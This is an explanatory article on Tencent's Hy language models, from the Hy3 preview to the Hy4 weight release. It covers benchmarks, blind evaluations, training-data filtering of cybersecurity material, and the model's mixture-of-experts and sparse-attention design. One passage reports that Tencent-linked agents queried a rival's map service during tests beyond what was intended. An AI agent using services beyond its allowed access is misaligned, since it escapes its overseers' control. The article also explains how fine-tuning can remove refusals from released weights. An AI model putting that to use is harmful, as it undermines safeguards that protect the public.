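# Tencent's release of the Hy4 model weights and its hosting on Together AI, November 2026

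## Open-weight models and Tencent's Hy series up to August 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent published the weights of Hy4, a language model with 770 billion parameters that takes text, images and video as input. Developers could download the model and run it themselves from that day, as TechNode reported in *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Together AI, a US company that runs open-weight models for paying customers, has added Hy4 to its service and tested it on rebuilding a chart from an image and writing a browser game from a single prompt.

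### Weights, tokens and kinds of model

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The calculation uses numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out more or less random. Training adjusts them, over an enormous body of text, until the model's predictions fit that text. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. A person can learn almost nothing by reading the numbers directly, but anyone who has the files and a program that carries out the calculation can run the model or train it further.

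A token is a piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one. A common rule of thumb is that four tokens equal about three English words. All three Hy models that Tencent released between April and August 2026 use a vocabulary of 120,832 tokens. A model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before calculating the next. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any attached documents and what the model has already written. A window of 256,000 tokens holds roughly 190,000 English words, and a window of one million holds about 750,000.

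A base model has only gone through pretraining, so it continues text, and if given a question it may well continue with more questions. An instruct model is the same model after further training on following requests, and it is the one people chat with. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* model card, the page that accompanies the download, lists the two as separate files. Tencent tested the base model mostly by placing a few solved examples before each question, so that a correct answer was the natural continuation. With four such examples, it scored 95.37 on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. A base model is mainly useful to developers who want to do the later training in their own way. Tencent's cards for the next two models, Hy3 and Hy4 preview, listed only instruct versions.

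### Open weights and open source

Tencent describes its Hy releases as open source. The term comes from ordinary software, where its meaning is fairly settled, but it fits language models badly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires a program to come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for an AI system when the organisation took up the question.

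A developer who has a model's weights can train them further on new examples, called fine-tuning, or store them in fewer bits to save memory. Some changes need more than the weights. To be certain that a model had learned nothing from a particular archive, a company would have to remove the archive from the training data and train the model again from the start.

The organisation's definition for AI therefore requires more than the parameters. According to passages quoted in *OSI AI* (2024), an essay critical of the definition, the developer must also release code that fully specifies how the data was processed and filtered and how the training was done. The essay criticises a different requirement, that the terms be ones the organisation has approved, which is not quite the same as requiring open source terms.

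RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, has described a scheme that makes finer distinctions. In the top category, the developer releases everything, including the training data. In the next, the developer releases the full training code but not necessarily the data. An "open weights" model has weights and code under an open source licence, while the rest stays private. A "weights available" model has a licence that restricts use in ways that open source does not permit. Hy4 preview is an open-weights model under this scheme because Tencent released its weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, with instructions for running and fine-tuning it, but without the training data. Tencent had released Hy3 preview under its own licence, so that model's category depends on what the licence forbids.

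### Three ways to use such a model

The simplest way to use a model is through its developer's own service. Tencent put Hy4 preview into its chatbot Yuanbao, its workplace assistant WorkBuddy and its coding tool CodeBuddy, and sold access to programmers through its cloud platform TokenHub. It charged $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens. Users don't need their own hardware to run the model, but every prompt goes to Tencent, and Tencent decides how long the model stays available.

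Because the weights are public, other companies, called inference providers, can offer the same model. Together AI is one of them, and it sells access by the request, in large batches, or on hardware reserved for one customer. Users who don't want to send data to Tencent can choose a provider in another country, and users who want a lower price can switch providers without changing models.

The remaining option is to run the model on one's own machines. Tencent's *Hy4 preview* card gives the commands for doing so with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs that load a model's weights and answer requests. Either program starts a server on the user's computer that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's commercial service, so software written for that service needs little more than a new address. Prompts stay on the user's machines, and no one else can withdraw or silently alter the copy.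 The obstacle is the model's size. Tencent's example commands spread Hy4 preview over eight graphics processors.

### From Hy3 preview to Hy4 preview

Hy is short for Hunyuan, the name of the series in China. Early in 2026, Tencent rebuilt the systems it uses for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Tencent said in April that this work began in February, but in July it said late January. Three releases built on this work followed in a little over four months.

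| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 preview | April 23 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy3 | July 6 | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 tokens |
| Hy4 preview | August 28 | 770 billion | 49 billion | about 1 million tokens |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model.

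Hy3 preview was the first model from the rebuilt systems. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in the announcement that the release would let the company collect feedback from users and outside developers before the official launch (Tencent, 2026).

That launch came in July. Hy3 has the same dimensions as its preview, including the number of layers, so any improvement came from the training that follows pretraining. According to Tencent's *Hy3* model card, the company gathered feedback from more than 50 products, then enlarged this later training and improved its data. The model's rate of making up facts fell from 12.5% to 5.4% in internal tests, and the share of long conversations in which it lost track of something fell from 17.4% to 7.9%. Tencent also fixed unreliable tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. On SWE-bench Verified, a public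 test built from real software bug reports, the listed score rose from 74.4 to 78. Tencent (2026) reported in its July announcement that average daily token consumption had increased twenty-fold since the preview. With Hy3, Tencent also moved from its own licence to Apache 2.0.

Hy4 preview, which TechNode dates to August 28, had 2.6 times as many total parameters as Hy3 and a context window about four times as long. Tencent says it also enlarged the training data. It built part of that data with its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security specialists, based on their daily work. The model still handled only text. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, an independent note on the release, Willison (2026) emphasizes the lack of vision support and gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, compared with 598 gigabytes for Hy3. The model card lists a score of 92.3 on GPQA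 Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 87.2 for Hy3 preview.

The new model also cost more than four times Tencent's lowest prices for Hy3 preview, which had been about $0.18 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens. Only repeated input read from a cache became cheaper, falling from about $0.06 to $0.042 per million tokens.

Tencent said in the announcement that Hy4 preview took part in its own development by proposing changes to training methods, data and evaluation, running the experiments and using the results in the next round. The company called this an early-stage loop of recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself. The only figure it gave for this was a 31.8% gain in throughput, the amount of text the serving system can process in a given time, after the model had worked on its own serving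 code. That gain makes the model cheaper to run but is not evidence that the loop made the model more capable.

### Why Tencent released an unfinished model

Tencent describes Hy4 preview in its model card as an early version with room for improvement in both pretraining and later training. The known issues include spending longer than necessary reasoning through complex tasks and tending to check its own work too much.

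Both faults concern the text a model writes before its answer. Like many current models, Hy4 preview first produces a reasoning trace, in which it plans, tries things out and corrects itself. In a sample from Willison's note, the model was asked to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It considered a helmet, then sunglasses, then water, and decided against each. In moderation, this kind of reasoning is how such models get hard problems right. But the model generates the trace one token at a time, so excess reasoning makes the user wait, and services commonly charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate.

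Hy3 gave direct answers by default and offered low and high levels of reasoning as options. Hy4 preview offered only high reasoning, which was the default, or none. Users who found the reasoning too long could turn it off, which probably means worse answers on difficult programming tasks, but they could not choose a lower level.

Tencent released the model in this condition for the reason Yao had given in April. "We would rather ship early and hear what breaks," Tencent wrote in its card, adding that this approach had made Hy3 substantially better. Hy3's record gives that claim some support, since the faults Tencent says it fixed are the kind that turn up in daily use and that public benchmarks tend to miss. The support is limited, however, because the error rates are Tencent's own and the company also increased the amount of reinforcement learning in the same months, so the figures cannot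 separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra training.

Releasing a model early also has a drawback for early adopters. In its November announcement of the finished Hy4, Tencent put the preview's rate of made-up facts at 12.95%, more than double the 5.4% it had reported for Hy3 in July. Tencent does not say whether the two figures come from the same test. If they do, developers who moved from Hy3 to the larger Hy4 preview in August got a model that made up facts more often.

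### The blind evaluation

To test whether the gains carried over to practical work, Tencent had 163 of its own experts rate the output of several models on 203 engineering tasks. The experts compared answers side by side without knowing which model had produced each one, and gave scores of up to 4. The rivals were GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two other large Chinese models.

Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, compared with 2.92 for GLM 5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3. It won 46.8% of its comparisons with GLM 5.3, tied 12.8% and lost 40.4%. Against Kimi K3, it won 51.2%, tied 7.9% and lost 40.9%. Tencent's description of the result as "slightly ahead" is generous.

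If each task counted once, the percentages match whole numbers of tasks exactly: 95 wins, 26 ties and 82 losses against GLM 5.3, and 104 wins, 16 ties and 83 losses against Kimi K3. If two models were equally good and each task without a tie was a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 82 would occur more than a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 104 to 83 about one time in seven. Neither result is strong evidence of a real difference. Hy4 preview won more often against Kimi K3 but had the larger lead in average score over GLM 5.3, so which rival was closer depends on the measure.

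Blinding reduces bias from raters' loyalty to their company's own model, but not from the choice of tasks. Tencent had built training data around the work of its own specialists, including software engineers, and then tested the model on engineering tasks with raters from the same company. An outside firm with different code and habits might rank the models in the opposite order. In the earlier evaluation, 270 experts gave Hy3 2.67 and GLM-5.1 2.51, which was a wider lead but over an older version of GLM. The rise from 2.67 for Hy3 to 2.99 for Hy4 preview does not measure progress between them, because the number of raters had changed and Tencent does not say that the tasks were the same.

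## The launch of November 4 and the sixteen days before the weights

On October 29, Dowson Tong, a senior executive vice president of Tencent, told a company conference that the finished Hy4 would come soon, along with a cheaper model called Hy4 flash. Both would understand images, according to TechNode's *Tencent says upcoming Hy4 and Hy4 flash models will support visual understanding* (2026). Tencent launched Hy4 on November 4. Customers could not yet download it, but they could use it that day in Tencent's products and through outside services such as OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. In its announcement, Tencent promised the weights and system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests, "in the coming days".

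Tencent kept the preview's price per token. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halved this price on TokenHub until the end of the year and gave WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy users a limited free quota until November 15. The model was therefore cheap to try from the first day, but only as hosted by Tencent.

### Image understanding and computer use

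The preview handled only text, so a user who wanted a web page changed had to describe the layout in words. Hy4 accepts a screenshot instead. Tencent says the model can also analyze complex charts, process fine detail in images and solve math problems that depend on a picture.

Computer use builds on this ability. The model receives a picture of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing a line, and receives a new picture showing the result. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it. This allows a model to operate programs that offer no other connection to outside software. Hy4 can also work at a command line, where it types instructions and reads text back. Tencent trained it specifically on Blender, a 3D modeling program, and on computer-aided design software.

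A reporter for the Chinese technology site Zhidx (智东西) tested Hy4 before the launch and described the results in *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模* (2026). In the most demanding test, the reporter uploaded a flat picture of Tencent's penguin mascot and asked for a 3D model in Blender that could serve as a gadget's case, with space in the belly for a screen. After 17 minutes, Hy4 produced a first version with the red scarf, the round belly and the space for the screen. It had also added openings for a USB-C port, a speaker and a microphone without being asked. The likeness was only fair, and six rounds of corrections took about another half hour. The penguin's left eye is an upright white oval, but Hy4 kept drawing a black arc through several rounds, until it enlarged the reference picture four and then eight times.

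Hy4 also operated the desktop version of the messaging app WeChat. It posted comments and scrolled through a group chat to summarize the work messages, which took about two minutes. When posting, it clicked accurately but slowly, and the reporter could not use the computer while the model was using the mouse. The reporter also asked for a presentation on SpaceX's third-quarter results. One of the source files was blocked in the reporter's region, so Hy4 searched for the information elsewhere and mentioned the problem in its answer. The few figures the reporter checked were correct.

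Someone with early access from Tencent tried each of these few tasks only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often Hy4 succeeds. They are more useful for showing how it fails. In the penguin test, Hy4 checked dimensions well, since Blender reports those as numbers, but was much worse at judging whether the result looked right. The reporter also found that it kept to the original goal throughout, although the job used about 500,000 tokens of context.

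### From the launch to the weights

Tencent's promise was vaguer in Chinese than in English. *腾讯混元发布Hy4大模型* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, says that the weights would come "近期", which means "soon" or "in the near future", while the English wording was "the coming days". Some preparation for outside use had already begun. Tencent had worked with the developers of vLLM and SGLang on support for the model, and on November 2 a contributor proposed a Hy4 deployment guide for the version of vLLM that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

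In the meantime, Tencent launched Hy4 flash through its apps and cloud service on November 16 and published the model's weights on November 18, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). The model has about 224 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them for each token, roughly a quarter as many as Hy4. It takes text and images and has a context window of up to one million tokens. Tencent aims it at everyday work such as research, documents and spreadsheets. Developers could download a standard version, a smaller FP8 version and a base model under the Tencent Hy License.

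Flash also addresses the preview's best-known fault, its overlong reasoning. On November 21, Tencent's model team answered questions on Reddit for two hours. When one user complained that Hy4 sometimes took too long, the team replied that it had built Hy4 for maximum intelligence and that long reasoning was a known issue, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. It had distilled Hy4's abilities into flash, training the smaller model to reproduce what the larger one does, and had used reinforcement learning to keep flash's reasoning shorter. The team called overthinking the hardest behavior to fix after pretraining.

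The weights of Hy4 itself appeared on November 20, sixteen days after the launch. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives no reason for the interval. Flash had needed only two days. A gap of this length is not unusual, though. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It published the weights twelve days later, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

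For those sixteen days, outsiders could test Hy4 only as a service, by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. They could not inspect the files, keep the version fixed or check whether Tencent had changed anything between tests. Most published claims about Hy4's quality date from this period or earlier.

### The blind test with finance professionals

Tencent's most carefully described evaluation is another blind test, in finance, which the model team ran with the company's Tencent Financial Technology division. They recruited 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, and used 579 tasks taken from real work. Tencent says about 70% of the professionals have more than five years of experience.

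| Model | Average score | Hy4's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 3.04 | none |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 2.97 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.68 | 0.36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.68 | 0.36 |

The design improves on the August test of the preview, which had only 203 tasks and whose 163 raters all worked for Tencent. Outsiders, who have no obvious reason to favor Tencent, made up 72% of the finance panel.

Tencent published the average scores but not their spread, so readers have to guess how much of each lead could be chance. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of one point across tasks, the average difference over 579 tasks has a standard error of 1/√579, or about 0.04. On that assumption, Hy4's lead of 0.36 over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 is more than eight times the standard error and almost certainly real for tasks of this kind. Its lead of 0.07 over the DeepSeek model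 is less than twice the standard error, so a new set of tasks could plausibly reverse the order.

The restriction to "tasks of this kind" is important because Tencent had trained Hy4 on thousands of simulated or specialized finance workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks based on fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investing. A test on the same profession can show that the training worked, and the result is useful to a bank that wants help with that work. But it is weak evidence that Hy4 is the better model in general, because Tencent chose the field, the tasks, the rivals and which results to publish, and nobody else can repeat the test without the materials.

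Tencent's claim of first place covers only open models, which also reflects the choice of rivals. In a blog post about the launch, the company said Hy4 still trailed the best closed models considerably, especially on Tencent's own difficult tests of advanced mathematics, long software projects, model development and questions about images. According to 智东西, Tencent's table of public benchmarks also shows Hy4 behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

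### Error rates and other internal figures

Tencent reported that Hy4's hallucination rate had fallen 44% since the preview, from 12.95% to 7.2%, and that errors caused by unsupported assumptions had fallen 76%, from 23.1% to 5.6%. Tencent links these reductions to training the model to search for current information, combine several sources and check that they agree. If the tests allowed searching, the model may do less well when it has to answer from memory, for instance on a company's own machines without an internet connection.

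The two figures must have different bases. An unsupported assumption would normally count as a kind of hallucination, yet the preview's rate for assumptions was almost twice its rate for hallucinations overall. The announcement doesn't define either measure. Tencent may have used separate sets of questions, or 23.1% may be a share of errors rather than answers. The improvement over the preview is probably real, since Tencent presumably ran the same test on both models, but the absolute figures are hard to use. Even 7.2% is higher than Hy3's 5.4%, though Hy4's test may have been harder.

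Tencent's game development scores have a similar problem. The company reported gains of 19.1% and 9.8% over the preview on the GameDev and GameLogic benchmarks but did not release the underlying scores, as Dotson (2026) points out in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*. A gain of 19.1% could mean a rise from 10 to about 12 or from 80 to about 95.

Some users in the Reddit session asked why Tencent had left out common benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. The team answered that these had saturated, meaning good models now score so close to the maximum that the tests hardly separate them, and that it preferred newer ones such as Agents' Last Exam. This is a fair argument for GPQA Diamond, on which the preview had already scored 92.3, but less convincing for SWE-bench Verified, where Hy3's listed score was 78. Leaving both out also makes it harder to track progress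 between Hy models.

Outsiders could check one group of claims before Hy4's weights appeared. Tencent had used Hy4 with Hyra 2.0, a software system for running research agents, to develop two small scientific models, and it released both. One, HyCell, represents the state of individual cells. Tencent tested it on seven cell datasets excluded from its training and found that it matched Stack, the best existing model, with about one-fourteenth as many parameters. The other, HyPDE, predicts how physical systems such as fluids change over time. It made smaller errors than the main competing model, Walrus, on 9 of 13 simulation datasets when predicting a single step and on 8 of 13 for the longest predictions. Tencent ran these comparisons itself, but other laboratories can download the models and run their own.

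Tencent also reported that Hy4 had found bottlenecks in the system used to pretrain a smaller model of the same design and raised its training speed by 20.1%. Like the preview's work on its own serving code, this saves computing time but is little evidence of whether the resulting models are better.

### An outside ranking

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published its own results on launch day, which Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports. On the Vals Index, which combines practical tasks, Hy4 scored 59.35%, compared with 53.21% for the preview, and ranked 13th of 33 models and fourth among those with open weights. Its score on command-line tasks rose from 8.08% to 39.39%. These percentages match 8 and 39 of 99 tasks, an increase too large to be luck even on a fairly small test.

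Vals AI's results thus confirm that Hy4 is clearly better than the preview, but they do not confirm the ranking in Tencent's finance test. The three open-weight models ahead of Hy4 on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were the same three it had beaten in Tencent's test. Both results can be right, since finance professionals may prefer Hy4's reports while another model completes more tasks across a wider range. The index matters more for a developer choosing a general-purpose model, but the finance test gives a securities firm a reason to try Hy4.

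### Filtering the cybersecurity data

Tencent presented Hy4 as a more cautious release than its predecessors. It limited the model's cybersecurity training data to defensive material and removed content on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, reverse engineering is working out how a program functions from its finished form, and penetration testing is attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Reuters describes the decision in the context of a series of AI-driven cyberattacks worldwide.

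Defensive and offensive security work overlap. Tencent kept material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. Defenders need these because a developer who can't reproduce a bug will have trouble fixing it, but an attacker can often turn one into an exploit with moderate extra work. The filter also hinders defenders somewhat, since they use reverse engineering to study malicious software and penetration testing to check their own networks.

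Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post article, states that Tencent removed Hy4's ability to hack. According to 智东西, Tencent claimed less in its blog post, saying that it left offensive hacking material out of the training data to avoid increasing such abilities. A model that programs well can still work out part of an attack from general knowledge of software. Tencent's own Xuanwu and Keen security laboratories tested the finished model and found no significant risk in the offensive abilities they examined, according to Radar Digital. An outside team with more time or other methods might find more.

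A data filter also does not affect how a company supervises its AI agents. In October, agents connected with Tencent's cloud business had looked up information in Amap, a map service of its competitor Alibaba, while browsing the web during tests of other companies' models. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), which relays a longer Reuters report, Tencent described the behavior as unintended, promised tighter control over its agents' internet access, and said that its own Hy models had not been involved.

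### Biology and the safety card

The sources describe an assessment for biology but no comparable filter. Tencent's internal experts reviewed records of Hy4's step-by-step work on biological problems. They found that its knowledge of basic biology was strong, but that it had limited ability to turn that knowledge into a workable experimental plan and was clearly behind the leading models at designing open-ended experiments. Tencent concluded that Hy4 did not noticeably lower the barrier to causing biological or chemical harm.

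This safety margin comes from something the model can't yet do, so it may shrink as Tencent improves its models. Around the time of the launch, Yao Shunyu, the company's chief AI scientist, warned that AI in general would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug development but also create risks of bioweapons and new pandemics, as BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports.

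Tencent published the system card with the weights on November 20. According to 凤凰网, the card describes how Tencent evaluated Hy4's safety, the results and the known risks. Developers could therefore read it before deciding whether to build on the model, but outside specialists could not use it to look for gaps in the tests before anyone could download the weights. Publishing the card on November 4 would have given them sixteen days to do so.

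### What happens to the safeguards after download

A company that serves a model itself can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and correct a dangerous fault overnight. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model as they like, including for cyberattacks. Webster adds that the Chinese government wants both open models and control over their risks, and has not settled how to balance the two. Filtering the training data suits a company in that position because it is one of the few safeguards that remain after release.

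Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than most other safeguards inside the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals. A base model may have no refusals to remove. If the developer left the dangerous material out, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill.

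*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for this approach. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given protections after pretraining, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

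That exception matters for Hy4 because it can search the web and take in about a million tokens at once, so a user could give it many hacking manuals without changing its weights. The study also removed the material before pretraining, whereas Tencent says only that it filtered during training. It is therefore unclear how much offensive material the model saw earlier. Knowledge of pathogens is also easier to isolate than hacking knowledge, which draws on the same programming skills that Tencent worked hard to improve.

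Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reports. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so it kept more than four-fifths of the improvement despite the filter. Both scores predate any attempt to fine-tune the missing skills back into the model.

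If Tencent's filter works about as well as Moonshot's, it makes Hy4 somewhat less useful to attackers, but they can still gain most of the benefit of its general programming ability. The filter should hinder an unskilled user more than an organized group that can assemble its own training data. Its effect on overall risk is smaller still as long as attackers who find Hy4 inadequate can download another model.

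## What Tencent published on November 20 and how the model works

The main download on November 20 was the instruct model. Tencent released it with deployment instructions for vLLM and SGLang, fine-tuning resources and the safety card. TechNode links to the company's Hy4 repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tencent also published a base model, which is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as Hy4-base, according to *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), an article on Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows models people can run themselves.

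### The downloads

Local Model Watch dates the base model's repository to November 18, two days before the announcement. The site's *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026) also dates flash a day too early, so these dates probably mark when Tencent created the repositories, before making them public. The site lists Tencent's own licence for the base model, while TechNode gives Apache 2.0 for the flagship.

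Like flash, the preview came with an FP8 version, which stores each parameter in one byte instead of two. TechNode's report on Hy4 doesn't mention one, but it probably exists, since the example commands on Tencent's card for the preview load the FP8 files. The card also links to copies of the preview on three Chinese sites, ModelScope, GitCode and CNB, which Tencent may well have used again for Hy4.

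Besides the weights, Tencent provided a ready-made software package for each of the two serving programs, according to the preview's instructions. The packages include settings that separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from its answer. Tencent also provided a fine-tuning guide and AngelSlim, a toolkit for compressing models. 智东西 reports that the guide for Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which a contributor proposed before the launch, covers running the model on one machine, on several machines, or with some machines processing prompts while others generate answers.

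Most developers will want the instruct model. A legal publisher, however, might start from the base model, continue pretraining it on an archive of court decisions, and then teach it to answer in the publisher's house style. The publisher could technically do the same with the instruct model, but long training on raw text tends to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, and the behavior that remains includes Tencent's choices, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

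Researchers can also use the base model to find out which abilities and faults came from pretraining and which came later, by running the same test on both sets of weights. They could not do this with the preview, which was released without a base model.

### One token's path through the network

Hy4 first replaces each token with a list of 6,144 numbers, which it looks up in a table. The list then goes through 78 layers in order. Every layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes the token's own numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

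In most language models, each layer adds its result to a single running total. The preview keeps four running totals in parallel and exchanges information between them, a technique Tencent calls identity hyper-connections. This gives later layers more ways to use what earlier layers computed.

The feed-forward step holds most of the parameters. In the first layer it is dense, meaning every token uses all of it. In the other 77 layers, Tencent split it into many smaller networks, called experts. A router, which is a small set of weights, calculates a score for each expert from the token's current numbers. In the preview, each of these layers has 256 routed experts, and only the eight with the highest scores process the token. The layer adds up their results, normally counting those from higher-scoring experts more heavily. The layer also has one shared expert, which processes every token.

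The router chooses experts for each token at every layer, so it may send two neighboring words to quite different experts. The experts develop their roles during training, and it is often hard to say what a particular one does. Despite the name, an expert is not necessarily a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry.

The preview's card gives enough dimensions to check the parameter counts. Each expert has an internal width of 2,048. If it consists of the usual three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, it has about 37.7 million parameters. The 257 experts in each of 77 layers then hold 747 billion parameters, or 97% of the model. The nine experts that process a given token in each layer hold about 26 billion in total. The 23 billion parameters outside the experts, most of them in the attention steps, are used for every token. That makes 49 billion parameters used per token, which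 matches the figure Tencent reports.

Local Model Watch's specifications for the final Hy4 leave out the number of experts, but this calculation helps fill the gap. The final model matches the preview in total and active parameters, number of layers, width and vocabulary. A different number of experts would fit those totals only if Tencent had also changed the size of each expert, so the final model almost certainly still has 256 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. Since the network kept its dimensions, Hy4's gains over the preview must come mainly from training. 智东西 reports that Tencent considerably expanded both pretraining and later training between the preview and the final model.

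With this design, Hy4 needs about as much computation per token as a dense model of 49 billion parameters, although a server must keep all 770 billion in memory because the next token may need any of them. A less obvious drawback is that when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one runs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company's training and serving software could send the same input to different experts. This destabilized reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek recorded the experts used in serving and enforced the same choice in training. For the same reason, two companies that host Hy4 from identical files may return slightly different answers.

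### How sparse attention works

Hy4-base's page cites two papers, *DeepSeek-V3.2* and a later one on a method called IndexCache. Tencent wrote neither. Together, the papers explain most of what Tencent calls "Gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention with IndexCache", the part of the model that handles long inputs.

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every token before it and uses the results to set how much information it takes from each. For a full window of 1,048,576 tokens, this takes about 550 billion comparisons in each layer for each of the layer's 64 attention heads, which pick up different kinds of relation between tokens. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

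DeepSeek's method, with the dimensions from the preview's card, adds a cheap preliminary search:

1. A small component called the indexer produces a short key of 128 numbers for every token and stores it.
2. For the current token, it also produces 32 short queries of the same length, each with a weight.
3. It scores every earlier token by comparing that token's key with all 32 queries.
4. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs the full attention calculation on those alone.

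*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the score of an earlier token *s* for the current token *t* as

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · max(0, q(t, j) · k(s)).

Here k(s) is the earlier token's key, q(t, j) is query number *j* and w(t, j) is its weight. The product q · k is large when the two lists of numbers point in a similar direction. Poor matches produce negative products, which the formula sets to zero.

With this selection, processing a window of 1,048,576 tokens takes about 2.1 billion comparisons per head in each layer, 256 times fewer than without it. Short texts see no saving, because the selection keeps all of a token's predecessors when there are fewer than 2,048.

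The selection is only useful if the indexer finds the tokens that full attention would have weighted most heavily. DeepSeek started from a finished model with full attention and trained it in two stages. It first trained only the indexer, with the rest of the model frozen, to reproduce the distribution of full attention's weights. This stage ran for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on about 944 billion tokens, so that the rest of the network could adapt.

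DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous model, on short or long texts. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher. But DeepSeek trained its model on sequences of 128,000 tokens, and at that length the last token uses about one in 64 of the tokens before it. The Hy4 preview's model card gives the same limit of 2,048 tokens, so at the end of Hy4's full window the last token uses one in 512. Quality would drop first on questions that depend on thousands of scattered passages.

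"Gated" refers to a separate addition, a gate that multiplies each number in the attention result by a factor between zero and one, which the model calculates from the current token. This helps because attention weights have to add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, and models often put the surplus weight on the first token of the text. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) summarizes experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which gates reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 47% to under 5%. The gates also made training more stable, so developers could use higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step).

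### Reusing the selection across layers

The indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each score takes little compute, but the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, and in DeepSeek's design every layer runs its own indexer. Much of this work is redundant. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, found that neighboring layers select 70% to 100% of the same tokens (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *IndexCache*).

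The solution is to let most layers skip the search. A "full" layer runs its indexer and saves the list of selected tokens. The "shared" layers after it use that list until the next full layer replaces it. Each layer still computes its own attention over the selected tokens, so two layers with the same list can draw different information from those tokens.

Keeping an indexer in only every fourth layer noticeably hurt quality in an existing model, because some layers, especially early ones, depend much more than others on their own selection. Bai and colleagues therefore began with all indexers in place and removed them one at a time. At each step, they tried every remaining candidate and removed the one whose absence least impaired the model's predictions on a fixed set of texts. They also found that regular spacing can work if each remaining indexer is trained on the average attention pattern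 of all the layers it serves.

The researchers measured speed on a model with 30 billion parameters and 47 layers. "Reading" is the time to process the prompt, and "writing" is the output speed for a single request.

| Context in tokens | Reading, all indexers | Reading, one in four | Writing, all indexers | Writing, one in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 s | 0.45 s | 73.5 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s |
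| 60,000 | 3.38 s | 2.59 s | 67 tokens/s | 89.5 tokens/s |
| 120,000 | 8.57 s | 5.66 s | 63 tokens/s | 88 tokens/s |
| 200,000 | 19.5 s | 10.7 s | 58 tokens/s | 86 tokens/s |

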